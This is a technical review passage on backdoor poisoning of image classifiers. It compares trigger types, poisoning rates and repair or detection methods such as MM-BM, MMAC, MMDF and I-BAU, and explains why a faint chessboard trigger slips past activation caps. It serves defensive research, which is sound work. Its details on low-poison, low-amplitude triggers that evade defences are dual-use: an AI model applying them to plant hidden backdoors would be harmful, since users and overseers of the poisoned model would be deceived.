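The alternative is to equalise effort. Li and colleagues gave nearly all their all-to-one CIFAR-10 attacks 100 poisoned images per source class, and Dunnett and colleagues ran every attack at the same three ratios. However, some triggers then produce much weaker backdoors than others, so a low ASR after repair may only reflect a low ASR at the start. Either design is acceptable, but each suits a different question, so a paper should state which one it uses.

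### How many poisoned images does a backdoor need?

Papers most often vary attack strength by changing the number of poisoned images, but they report that number in different ways. Dunnett and colleagues divide it by the number of clean images, while Yang and colleagues divide it by the total. A ratio of 10% by the first definition is 9.1% by the second if the attacker adds images. Li and colleagues give a count per source class, which must be multiplied by nine to get the total for an all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10. Reporting the total number of poisoned images in the training set avoids this confusion.

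A small example in *MM-BD* shows the effect of the number of poisoned samples. The researchers trained a small network on points in a plane, with three classes of 500 points each, and added either 10 or 100 backdoor points. ASR was 92% with 10 backdoor points and 99% with 100. But the model's score for the target class stood out from its scores for the other classes much more with 100. So extra poison can keep changing a model after ASR has almost stopped rising, and two backdoors with nearly the same ASR may not be equally easy to find.

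The same paper varies the poisoning rate on real images for the clean-label attack, which poisons only the target class. The highest rate is 25%, which must be a share of the target class, because a quarter of the whole training set would be 12,500 images and the class has only 5,000. The last column gives the ASR after Wang and colleagues' capping repair.

| Share of target class poisoned | Images | ASR before repair | Models detected | ASR after repair |
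|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20 | 11.3% | 1 of 10 | 1.7% |
| 1.5% | 75 | 65.1% | 6 of 10 | 1.7% |
| 6% | 300 | 88.3% | 8 of 10 | 1.6% |
| 25% | 1,250 | 94.1% | 10 of 10 | 1.8% |

The detector did better as the attack got stronger. The nine models it missed at the lowest rate should count little against it, because the backdoor worked on only about one image in nine.

In their December 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues instead aimed to use the lowest poisoning rate that still gives an ASR of about 90%, because that makes detection hardest. The table compares their single-source attacks on CIFAR-10 with those of the other two groups. Each entry gives the number of poisoned images, then the ASR before any defence.

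| Trigger | Wang and colleagues, S | Li and colleagues, all-to-one | Yang and colleagues, one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 2,000; 99.9% | 900; 96.9% | 100; 90.5% |
| Single pixel | 1,000; 91.1% | 900; 89.1% | 1,500; 93.0% |
| BadNet | 500; 99.4% | 900; 95.7% | 50; 92.2% |
| Blend | 1,000; 96.4% | 900; 97.3% (Hello Kitty picture) | 1,000; 90.5% |

In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues used 2,000 poisoned images for the chessboard, more than for any other trigger, but it seems to need far fewer. Yang and colleagues needed only 100 at the same amplitude, fewer than for the single pixel or the blended patch. Li and colleagues also had a strong attack with 900 images and a fainter chessboard. Heavy poisoning could therefore partly explain why the chessboard resisted some defences in *MM-BD*.

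The blend row shows why such comparisons need caution. Li and colleagues blended in a different trigger, a whole picture of Hello Kitty. The other two groups poisoned 1,000 images with what both describe as the same patch at the same opacity, yet their ASRs still differ by six points. One of these groups trained for 60 passes and the other for 100.

A bigger problem is that Yang and colleagues' all-to-one results on CIFAR-10 match those for the M ensembles in *MM-BD*, although the poisoning rates differ, so the table omits them. Yang and colleagues give rates of 0.1% for BadNet, 0.5% for the chessboard and the single pixel, and 5% for the blended patch, while the rates in *MM-BD* were 1%, 4%, 2% and 2%. Yet the ASR and clean accuracy are the same to two decimal places for all four triggers, and separate training runs would almost never agree on all eight numbers. The two papers share two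 authors, so Yang and colleagues may have reused older models or figures. These entries are therefore poor evidence that 50 poisoned images are enough for an all-to-one BadNet attack. They also weaken one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, in which the UNICORN detector falls from a published 95% on BadNet at a 5% rate to 54% at 0.1%.

On other datasets, the "lowest" poisoning rates are sometimes not very low. With seven source classes on GTSRB, Yang and colleagues poisoned 3.2% of the training set for BadNet and got an ASR of 100%, though a lower rate would presumably have reached 90%. On their 40-class version of TinyImageNet, the blended patch needed a rate of 10% with all classes as sources and 14% with seven, so a trigger that needs little poisoned data on small images can need much more on larger ones.

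### Amplitude, patch size and opacity

The other controls change the trigger itself. One is amplitude, which applies to additive triggers. For the chessboard, Li and colleagues tried amplitudes from 2/255 to 6/255 in steps of 1/255, a threefold increase. Researchers should report whether they vary the amplitude in the poisoned training images, the test images or both. Varying both means training a new model at each amplitude. Varying only the test images avoids this and takes much less compute, but it measures how well one fixed backdoor responds to fainter or stronger versions of its trigger.

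Patch size has been studied less. In these studies, researchers enlarged a patch when a dataset was too hard for the small version, as with the 5-by-5 BadNet patch on TinyImageNet. The images, network and number of classes changed too, so we can't tell how much patch size affected the defence. A proper sweep would test 2-by-2, 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10 with everything else kept the same. Patch size also needs an upper limit, because no repair can recover the true class of an image if the patch hides its subject.

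Yang and colleagues ran the only opacity sweep, using an unusual trigger. For each poisoned image, they cut a random 8-by-8 piece from a 16-by-16-pixel picture of a dog's face and blended it into the image. The target class was dog. As opacity rose from 0.2 to 0.8, which quadruples the change to each pixel, ASR rose from 88% to 100%, and clean accuracy stayed between 91.2% and 91.5%. Their improved version of the *MM-BD* detector identified every model up to an opacity of 0.5, but only 90% at 0.8.

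Here the stronger attack was slightly harder to detect, the reverse of the clean-label result. This is probably because the trigger is a dog's face. The detector ignores features that normally belong to the target class, and at higher opacity the trigger looks more like an ordinary dog. A patch of random noise shouldn't have this advantage, so this sweep can't replace one on the standard blended trigger. It does show that raising the opacity and adding poisoned images can have opposite effects on detection, even though both increase ASR.

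### Are weak backdoors harder to remove?

A faint backdoor may be harder to defend against because it leaves fewer of the unusual signals that most defences rely on. The most direct evidence comes from the chessboard sweeps of Li and colleagues, who applied six repair methods to all-to-one attacks of different strengths. In one sweep they varied the number of poisoned images from 50 to 250 per source class, apparently at an amplitude of 2/255. In the other they varied the amplitude, apparently with 100 images per class. The table gives the ASR that remained after repair, in per cent.

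| Images per class | Amplitude | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | ANP | NAD | ARGD | BNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2/255 | 0.6 | 7.9 | 19.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2/255 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 85.4 | 0.7 or 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 2/255 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 54.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 2/255 | 0.6 | 50.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 250 | 2/255 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3/255 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 98.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
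| 100 | 4/255 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 63.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5/255 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 36.7 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 6/255 | 0.7 | 20.5 | 25.5 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

ANP is Wu and Wang's pruning method, and BNA is Li and colleagues' own method, which shifts the network's internal signals back to their normal range. I-BAU, NAD and ARGD retrain the model in different ways. NAD has two values in the second row because the two sweeps give different results at the point where they should meet.

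Only ANP's results fit the idea that weak backdoors are harder to remove. It left the trigger working on 98% of images at 3/255 and on 26% at 6/255. Li and colleagues suggest that a faint trigger affects many units a little, so deleting a few doesn't disable it. The poisoning sweep supports the idea less clearly, since ANP did better with 50 images per class than with 100 or 150. It reached near-zero ASR at 200 and 250, but clean accuracy dropped to 82% and then 76%. I-BAU's results vary with no visible trend, and the remaining four methods have a low ASR throughout.

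Even the ANP trend is less reliable than it looks. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested ANP on five chessboard attacks with 100 images per class at a strength of 2/255. The average ASR after repair was 34%, but the sweep gives 85% for the same setting. For I-BAU, the main experiment gives 20% and the sweep 0.4%. If results at one strength can differ by 50 points, a difference of 70 points between two strengths may be partly due to chance. The sweeps also omit the ASR before repair at each strength, so the weakest attacks may have had a lower ASR to begin with.

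Recovered accuracy, the share of triggered images assigned their true class, shows a clearer trend in the opposite direction. As the chessboard's amplitude rose from 2/255 to 6/255, recovered accuracy fell from 84% to 79% for Neural Cleanse, 86% to 79% for NAD, 87% to 82% for ARGD and 89% to 84% for BNA. These methods stopped the attack at every amplitude, but they left more images misclassified when the chessboard was stronger.

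In broader tests, Dunnett and colleagues compared poisoning ratios of 1%, 5% and 10% and found that the ratio mattered less than the dataset, the attack or the amount of clean data. This contradicts BackdoorBench, an earlier benchmark whose software they used. The exception was FT-SAM, which retrains a model so that small changes to its parameters do little harm. They write that its ASR was "significantly impacted" at lower ratios, which presumably means it got worse. But their lowest ratio, 1%, equals the BadNet rate in *MM-BD* and is ten times the rate Yang and colleagues used for their single-source BadNet attacks. They also did not test chessboard or single-pixel triggers. The clean-label sweep included lower rates, and the capping method left an ASR below 2% at every rate in that sweep.

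Weak poisoning can make a backdoor harder to detect, and faint triggers may be a particular problem for pruning. There is no good evidence that weak backdoors are harder to remove in general.

### A strength grid for one trigger

Li and colleagues' two sweeps vary the poisoning level at one fixed amplitude and the amplitude at one fixed poisoning level, so they share only one combination. A grid also covers the other combinations. For the chessboard on CIFAR-10, a workable grid has four amplitudes and four poisoning levels, with ten all-to-one attacks in each of the 16 cells. Each cell should use the same ten target classes, one per attack, so that differences between cells can't come from the choice of targets.

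The whole grid has 160 models. Wang and colleagues report 35 minutes for a normal 60-pass training run, so training them all would take about 93 hours on one graphics card like theirs.

The first result to publish is how many attacks work before any defence. The numbers below are invented.

| Amplitude | 90 poisoned images | 450 | 900 | 2,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
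| 2/255 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3/255 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 6/255 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Papers differ on how high the attack success rate (ASR) must be for an attack to count as working. Wang and colleagues treat an ASR above 80% as high in one experiment, while Yang and colleagues aim for about 90% but keep some attacks at 81% to 85%. Researchers also tend to drop failed attacks entirely. Dunnett and colleagues left out the LIRA attack because it performed poorly in early trials, and Li and colleagues left out the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-100 because they couldn't make it succeed.

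A stricter rule would count an attack as working if its ASR is at least 90% and its clean accuracy is within two points of the average for clean models. The researchers should set these limits before they run any defence and apply them to each attack separately, since an ensemble can average 91% ASR and still contain failures. Every defence is then tested against the same working attacks. Where fewer than eight of the ten attacks work, the cell should be marked "attack fails", with no defence score.

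Failed attacks should stay in the count rather than be retrained until they succeed. Otherwise a cell where attacks have a 40% chance of success would contain as many successful attacks as one where every attack works. Some bias remains because the attacks that pass at a weak setting are the luckier ones, which is why nearly empty cells are left unscored. Running the defences on the failed attacks too, and reporting those results separately, would show whether the success cut-off changes the ranking.

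The most useful comparison in this grid is between opposite corners. In the invented example, a very faint chessboard with 2,250 poisoned images and a much stronger one with 90 both work in nine cases out of ten. If their average ASRs are also close, a defence that removes only one of them must be responding to how the attacker planted the backdoor rather than to how successful the attack was.

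## Which defences remove which triggers, and why does the chessboard survive?

Wang and colleagues tried four repair methods on the ten CIFAR-10 ensembles in *MM-BD*. Only neural attention distillation (NAD) brought the average ASR below 10% in every ensemble, including for the chessboard, but it lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 10 points. Their own method, MM-BM, caps the signals inside the network. With 20 clean images per class, it disabled most backdoors that had a small, local trigger, but the chessboard still worked on more than 99% of images.

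### Three methods that retrain the model

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes on one number, its activation. In most image networks, a unit turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so activations have no upper limit. Neural Cleanse unlearning, fine-pruning and NAD all change these weights.

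As described earlier, Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that sends clean images to the target class $t$, then fine-tunes the model to ignore it (the unlearning step). In symbols, the search looks for a mask $m$ and colours $u$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot u),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model answers $t$, $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues gave this method an advantage by always using the patch recovered for the true target class, even when the Neural Cleanse detector had missed it.

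Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor has its own units, which have low activations on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model, deletes the units with the lowest activations until accuracy has dropped by a set amount, and then fine-tunes the model to recover the accuracy. The defender doesn't need to guess anything about the trigger. But if the backdoor uses units that also respond to clean images, pruning leaves them in place.

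NAD also makes no assumption about the trigger. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the model, called the "teacher", on clean images, which weakens the backdoor somewhat. The defender then fine-tunes the original model to classify clean images correctly and to produce activations similar to the teacher's. Both rounds of training use only the clean set, so the model can lose some of what it learned from the much larger training set.

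### Capping activations with MM-BM

MM-BM (maximum-margin backdoor mitigation) caps a network's activations without changing its weights, because a backdoor tends to produce unusually large activations in some units. If a unit never goes above 2 on clean images and a trigger drives it to 9, a cap slightly above 2 removes most of the trigger's effect and barely affects clean images.

The difficulty is choosing the caps without seeing a trigger. Let $\sigma_l$ be the activations of layer $l$ and $z_l$ the list of caps for that layer. The capped layer outputs

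$$\bar\sigma_l = \min\{\sigma_l, z_l\}$$

unit by unit. Write $g_c(x)$ for the original model's score for class $c$, and $\bar g_c(x; Z)$ for the score when all the caps $Z$ are in place. Wang and colleagues look for the lowest caps that keep accuracy on the clean set $D$ above a floor $\pi$:

$$\min_{Z} \sum_{l=2}^{L} \lVert z_l\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D : \arg\max_c \bar g_c(x;Z) = y\}}{\#D} \ge \pi$$

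They set $\pi$ to 0.95. Since the uncapped models classify only about 91% of test images correctly, this presumably means 95% of the images the original model gets right.

Accuracy changes in jumps, as one image after another flips from right to wrong, so gradient descent cannot work on it directly. MM-BM therefore minimises a smooth substitute, in which $K$ is the number of classes:

$$L(Z,\lambda) = \frac{1}{\#D \times K}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c}\big[\bar g_c(x;Z)-g_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda\sum_{l=2}^{L}\lVert z_l\rVert_2$$

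The first term keeps the scores on clean images close to their original values. Each image provides ten target numbers instead of one label, which helps when there are few images. The second term pushes the caps down, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

1. Set every cap so high that it has no effect, for example at 100, and set $\lambda$ to a small value such as 0.1.
2. Move the caps a small step in the direction that lowers $L$.
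3. Measure the capped model's accuracy on the clean set. If it is at least $\pi$, multiply $\lambda$ by a fixed factor greater than 1, which tightens the caps in later steps. If it is lower, divide $\lambda$ by that factor.
4. Store the caps if they pass the accuracy test and are tighter than the best set so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the stored caps.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang and colleagues capped only the 1st, 5th and 9th convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. All activations in one feature map share a cap. In a standard ResNet-18, these three layers have 64, 64 and 128 filters, so MM-BM learns 256 caps, whereas fine-tuning adjusts about 11 million weights. This is probably why 200 images are enough for MM-BM. It took about 25 seconds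 per model, compared with 34 to 43 seconds for the other three methods.

### Scores on the ten ensembles

Each cell gives the average ASR after repair, then the average clean accuracy, both in per cent. The number in brackets is how many clean images per class the method used.

| Ensemble | No defence | Neural Cleanse (500) | Fine-pruning (500) | NAD (250) | MM-BM (20) | MM-BM, then fine-pruning (500) |
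|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard-S | 99.9 / 91.3 | 39.5 / 87.0 | 31.9 / 90.7 | 3.2 / 82.7 | 99.4 / 90.4 | 55.2 / 90.1 |
| Chessboard-M | 99.9 / 91.1 | 38.5 / 87.7 | 52.4 / 90.6 | 3.0 / 81.1 | 99.5 / 90.7 | 53.1 / 90.2 |
| Single pixel-S | 91.1 / 91.8 | 26.9 / 90.8 | 61.1 / 91.2 | 3.6 / 83.5 | 7.8 / 87.4 | 2.4 / 90.1 |
| Single pixel-M | 91.3 / 91.1 | 61.2 / 86.0 | 71.6 / 91.5 | 2.2 / 84.3 | 9.0 / 88.3 | 2.4 / 89.7 |
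| BadNet-S | 99.4 / 91.6 | 21.8 / 84.9 | 86.7 / 91.2 | 8.8 / 87.5 | 3.1 / 87.2 | 1.2 / 90.0 |
| BadNet-M | 99.9 / 91.6 | 28.3 / 76.7 | 89.5 / 91.6 | 4.0 / 88.1 | 1.8 / 90.6 | 1.7 / 90.2 |
| Unicolour-S | 97.8 / 91.3 | 55.9 / 86.0 | 89.2 / 91.3 | 3.9 / 82.5 | 12.2 / 89.8 | 1.2 / 90.5 |
| Unicolour-M | 98.4 / 91.4 | 93.2 / 85.1 | 86.9 / 90.9 | 1.8 / 82.8 | 5.0 / 89.8 | 1.2 / 90.2 |
| Blend-S | 96.4 / 91.4 | 13.4 / 88.4 | 65.4 / 91.6 | 1.7 / 87.0 | 10.8 / 88.7 | 2.3 / 89.6 |
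| Blend-M | 96.9 / 91.5 | 47.5 / 88.2 | 75.5 / 91.6 | 2.1 / 88.4 | 9.9 / 90.8 | 2.3 / 89.9 |

The text describes the last set of results in the original table as MM-BM followed by fine-pruning, which uses 500 images. Some copies of the table label these results only "MM-BM", as if they came from the capping method with more clean images.

*MM-BD* sets the cut-off for a successful defence at an ASR of at most 10% and a clean accuracy of at least 87%. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning meet it in no ensemble, NAD in four, MM-BM in six and the combination in eight. Where NAD fails, it fails only on clean accuracy. Its models lost 3 to 4 points of accuracy for BadNet and blend, but 7 to 10 points for the other three triggers. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to fine-tuning on a small clean set, but the set was the same size every time, so this doesn't explain why the unicolour models lost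 about twice as much as the BadNet models.

As with detection, whether a trigger fits Neural Cleanse's patch assumption only roughly predicts how well the method removes it. BadNet and unicolour triggers both fit, yet the method left an ASR of 28% for BadNet-M and 93% for unicolour-M, compared with 39% for chessboard-M. Wang and colleagues say the outcome depends heavily on how well the search reconstructs the trigger and on settings such as the step size. A reconstructed patch can be good enough to reveal the target class but too unlike the real trigger for unlearning to work.

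Fine-pruning kept clean accuracy within a point of the original but did little to remove the backdoors. It assumes that a backdoor has its own units, which are mostly inactive on clean images, and that assumption is probably wrong. In a later paper, Wang and colleagues plotted activations for clean and triggered images and found feature maps that respond strongly to both. Fine-pruning did best on chessboard-S, the trigger on which MM-BM did worst. The standard deviation for fine-pruning on that trigger was 44 points, so it seems to have removed some of those backdoors almost completely and left others nearly intact.

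Combining the two methods helps with eight ensembles but not with the chessboard. For the local triggers, caps followed by fine-pruning reduced the ASR to between 1% and 2.4%, lower than either method alone, and clean accuracy stayed near 90%. For chessboard-M, the ASR was 53.1% with the combination and 52.4% with fine-pruning alone. For chessboard-S, fine-pruning alone also had the lower average ASR. The caps therefore seem to add nothing against this trigger, although Wang and colleagues present the combination as a large improvement for all the attacks.

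MM-BM also works poorly against the chessboard on GTSRB, the traffic-sign collection, where it reduced ASR only from 99.8% to 78.2%. Other additive triggers can also be hard to remove. After capping, the single pixel still had an ASR of 26.8% on GTSRB and 13.5% on CIFAR-100, while BadNet's ASR fell to 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and 1.3% on TinyImageNet.

### Why the chessboard gets past the caps

According to *MM-BD*, a change of 3/255 per pixel is too small to drive any unit to an extreme value. The paper suggests that training makes the attack reliable by spreading the backdoor over many units, each of which changes only moderately. A cap on unit values has to leave room for the values that clean images produce, so these moderate changes fit under it.

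The triggers differ widely in how much they can raise the output of a first-layer filter. Suppose the filter covers a 3-by-3 window, which holds 27 colour values, and has no weight larger than $w$. A window contains at most five raised chessboard pixels, so the chessboard can raise the output by at most $15 \times \frac{3}{255}\,w \approx 0.18w$. The single pixel can raise it by at most $3 \times \frac{75}{255}\,w \approx 0.88w$. A BadNet patch of uniformly distributed noise on a mid-grey background changes each value by 0.25 on average, so it can raise the output by about $6.8w$. The blended patch can raise it by a fifth of that, about $1.4w$.

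The chessboard has the smallest effect at any one place, but it can have that effect at about 500 places in the image, and later layers add up signals from different places. In an invented example, every unit is capped at 2.2. A noise patch drives one unit from 2 to 9, and the cap cuts the rise from 7 to 0.2. A chessboard raises 100 units from 1.0 to 1.1, and the caps remove none of the total rise of 10 because each unit stays below 2.2.

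Wang and colleagues support their account with plots of the caps for one BadNet-M attack and one chessboard-M attack. They learned the caps for the first convolutional layer from clean images, as usual, and then from triggered images labelled with the target class, to see how large the activations must be for the backdoor to work. With BadNet, some units needed much higher values than the clean caps allow, while the two sets of caps were much closer together with the chessboard. Their later plots agree, showing that the chessboard raised the largest activation in each feature map only slightly above the clean level, and much less than BadNet did.

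The plots show that the chessboard works without extreme activations in the plotted layer. Many units may carry the backdoor together, but this is still a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could reset a growing share of the units to their clean values and see whether ASR falls gradually or all at once. They could also raise the chessboard's amplitude step by step, keeping the number of poisoned images fixed, to see when the caps start to work. This second test would separate the effect of the chessboard's faintness from that of its heavier poisoning.

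The position of the caps may also matter. A chessboard model classifies almost every triggered image as a truck, so the small changes in the first layer must grow into a decisive difference before the output. The *MM-BD* detector, which uses only the output scores, detected most of the chessboard models from the target class's unusually large lead, which suggests that the later layers carry a large signal. MM-BM capped three layers in the first part of the network, partly to save time, and may have missed that signal.

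### Limiting the lead with MMAC

MM-BM lowers the caps themselves, although the sign of a backdoor that the same researchers use for detection is a class's lead over the others, called its margin. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, describe this mismatch as somewhat surprising. Their replacement, maximum-margin activation clipping (MMAC), keeps the first term of the MM-BM objective and changes the second:

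$$L(Z,\lambda) = \frac{1}{\#D \times K}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c}\big[\bar g_c(x;Z)-g_c(x)\big]^2 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_{x_{jc}}\Big[\bar g_c(x_{jc};Z)-\max_{k\ne c}\bar g_k(x_{jc};Z)\Big]$$

The new term is the largest lead that any image could give class $c$ over its nearest rival. To estimate it, MMAC starts from images of random noise and adjusts their pixels until the lead stops growing. It makes 50 images for each CIFAR-10 class, because different starting points lead to different maxima. It then holds the images fixed and adjusts the caps to shrink those leads, makes new images for the new caps, and repeats these steps for up to 300 rounds. The rule for $\lambda$ is the same as before. The search covers every class, so the defender doesn't need to know the target. This takes about 274 seconds per model instead of 25.

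An appendix to the same paper gives a partial argument for why this could stop a small additive trigger $v$. For a clean dog picture $x$, truck's lead over dog in the capped network is roughly

$$\bar g_{truck}(x+v)-\bar g_{dog}(x+v) \approx \big[\bar g_{truck}(x)-\bar g_{dog}(x)\big] + v\cdot\big[\nabla \bar g_{truck}(x)-\nabla \bar g_{dog}(x)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast a score changes as the pixels change. The first bracket is negative because the picture shows a dog. The backdoor works when the second part is large enough to make the sum positive. A unit at its cap no longer responds to small changes in its input, so capping can make the truck score less sensitive to the trigger. If this reduces the second part enough, the sum stays negative and the model still answers "dog".

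By this argument, capping may work, but it would fail on a dog picture with a chessboard if the picture left the important units below their caps. Those units would respond exactly as they did before, so neither the sensitivity nor the answer would change.

Wang and colleagues compared MMAC with older methods on all-to-one CIFAR-10 attacks, including the chessboard at 3/255, BadNet and the small blended patch. This comparison omitted the single-pixel and unicolour triggers. All entries except the number of clean images are percentages.

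| Method | Clean images per class | Chessboard ASR | Chessboard recovered accuracy | Chessboard ACC | BadNet ASR | Blend ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 99.26 | 0.59 | 91.26 | 99.41 | 95.08 |
| Neural Cleanse | 500 | 63.72 | 31.98 | 88.49 | 28.13 | 71.01 |
| Fine-pruning | 500 | 55.53 | 19.25 | 90.73 | 86.49 | 84.44 |
| NAD | 200 | 2.92 | 79.88 | 81.28 | 5.52 | 1.92 |
| I-BAU | 100 | 3.16 | 84.59 | 89.62 | 2.45 | 6.61 |
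| MM-BM | 50 | 81.77 | 14.19 | 88.48 | 1.49 | 3.45 |
| MMAC | 50 | 26.19 | 52.12 | 87.92 | 2.21 | 4.00 |
| MMDF | 50 | 0.45 | 67.35 | 89.12 | 0.09 | 1.24 |

MMAC cut the average chessboard ASR to 26.19%, with a standard deviation of 36.49 points. Such a large spread around a low average means that at least one backdoor still worked on more than half of the images. MMAC did slightly worse than MM-BM on BadNet and blended triggers, so limiting the lead helps against the chessboard but not against every trigger.

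I-BAU did better on the chessboard than either capping method. It searches for small additive changes that make the model err and fine-tunes the model to resist them, and the chessboard is one such change. In this comparison, the ASR after I-BAU was 3.16%, the model classified 84.59% of triggered images correctly, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Other studies report quite different results for I-BAU and Neural Cleanse on chessboards, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

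Faintness alone doesn't explain MMAC's results against the chessboard. In all-to-all attacks, where the trigger moves each class to the next, MMAC cut ASR from 89.64% to 2.42% and recovered the true class for 85.70% of triggered images. In attacks with one source class, it mostly failed, leaving an ASR of 57.96%. If the amplitude was the same in all these attacks, the changes reaching the first layer were equally faint, so what the model learned to do with the trigger must matter too. An all-to-all trigger has no single target, so it can't give one class an overwhelming lead. Its smaller effect on the class scores may be easier to cancel, but Wang and colleagues don't test this.

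### Testing each image with MMDF

The maximum-margin defence framework (MMDF) is the method mentioned earlier that runs a capped copy beside the original network, with the caps taken from MMAC. Suppose the original network assigns image $x$ to class $c^*$. MMDF measures how much that class's lead shrinks when the caps are on:

$$S(x) = \Big[g_{c^*}(x)-\max_{k\ne c^*} g_k(x)\Big] - \Big[\bar g_{c^*}(x;Z)-\max_{k\ne c^*}\bar g_k(x;Z)\Big]$$

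For a clean image, the lead should hardly change. Wang and colleagues compute $S$ for every image in the clean set, fit a bell curve to the results, and flag a new image if the curve gives a clean image less than a 0.5% chance of having an $S$ that large. For an unflagged image, the system returns the original network's prediction. For a flagged image, it returns either no prediction or the capped network's highest-scoring class other than $c^*$.

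This can work even when the caps have failed to change the answer. Say that a chessboard dog has a lead of 12 for truck in the original network and 3 in the capped one. Both networks answer "truck", so MMAC alone would be wrong. But the lead has shrunk by 9. If clean images typically shrink by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a drop of 9 is far outside the normal range. MMDF flags the picture, rules out truck and picks the next class, which may well be dog. (These numbers are invented.)

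On the chessboard, MMDF reached an average ASR of 0.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.64 points. This differs slightly from the ASR of a repaired model. It is mainly the rate at which the test misses triggered images, because a flagged image can't receive the class that the original network chose. Recovered accuracy was 67.35%, and about 32% of the triggered images ended up in a wrong class other than the attacker's target. I-BAU recovered 17 points more, so it would be the better choice here for a user who needs correct answers on triggered images.

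False alarms also lower accuracy, because MMDF rules out the correct answer when it flags a clean image that the original network classified correctly. On models with no backdoor, accuracy fell from 91.41% to 88.99%. Unflagged images keep their original answers, so MMDF must have flagged at least 2.4% of the clean images, about five times the nominal 0.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that a small clean set gives only a rough estimate of the normal range.

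The papers also describe the test differently. Wang and colleagues say in the overfitting paper that MMDF also flags every image on which the two networks disagree. Under that rule, clean accuracy could hardly exceed the capped network's own accuracy, which was 87.47% on these models. The reported 88.99% fits a test based only on $S$, so anyone reproducing MMDF would need to check which rule the code applies.

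Unlike model repair, MMDF leaves the backdoor in place. The original network still classifies every image that the test lets through, so anyone who copies that network alone or switches off the test has a working backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues define mitigation as removing the backdoor behaviour from the model itself, which MMAC attempts and MMDF does not. MMDF does count as mitigation under the broader definition, which includes changing how a model is run. The two networks share their weights, so MMDF needs little extra storage, but each image requires two passes.

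Ranking MMDF above I-BAU or NAD therefore means comparing a monitored system with single models. This is fair for a user who controls how the model runs, but MMDF does not produce cleaned weights that someone could publish or train further for another task.

MMDF is also less reliable against the chessboard outside the main CIFAR-10 setting. Average ASR was 4.56% with one source class, 9.95% for all-to-all attacks (worse than MMAC alone), 6.85% on CIFAR-100 and 17.95% on GTSRB. The standard deviation on GTSRB was 31.03 points over five models, so ASR must have stayed above 45% for at least one of them.

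### Newer defences and faint global triggers

Newer repair methods have been tested on several triggers that cover the whole image, but seldom on this chessboard. The method most similar to MM-BM is *UNIT*, which also caps activations and was published in 2024 by a separate group, Cheng, Shen and colleagues. It starts each cap at the unit's average activation on clean images plus four standard deviations, then lowers the caps as long as accuracy on held-out clean images drops by no more than 2 points. Unlike MM-BM, it caps every activation layer of a convolutional network, and it was given 5% of the training data, or about 250 images per class on CIFAR-10.

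UNIT lowered ASR from 99.8% to 1.74% for SIG, a pattern of stripes across the whole picture, and from 100% to 1.18% for a blended trigger. WaNet, which warps the image, still had an ASR of 2.44% after UNIT. Cheng and colleagues say WaNet is harder to separate from clean images because its triggers are spread out and resemble natural features. These results show that caps can stop a trigger that covers the whole image. But SIG stripes are usually much stronger than the chessboard's 3/255, so we can't tell from these results whether UNIT would stop the chessboard.

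Results from Cheng and colleagues make it more plausible that the position of the caps is part of the explanation. They examined the most important units in the twelfth layer of each backdoored model and found much larger activations for triggered images than for clean ones in all eleven attacks they plotted. If the chessboard also produces large activations that deep in the network, caps there might catch the trigger that MM-BM missed.

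Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, work even closer to the output. The last layer of a typical classifier is linear, like the simple model in which a trigger has to overcome twice the usual margin. Let $h_i$ be the list of activations that enters this layer for clean image $i$, and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. For each class, the method finds the smallest shift $s_k$ that would move every clean image into that class:

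$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_k\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(h_i+s_k)\ge 0 \;\text{ for every image } i \text{ and every } j\ne k$$

An unusually small shift marks the likely target class. The defender then fine-tunes the model to give clean images their correct labels both with and without that shift. This resembles Neural Cleanse unlearning, except that the defender searches activations and so needs no assumption about how the trigger looks in the image.

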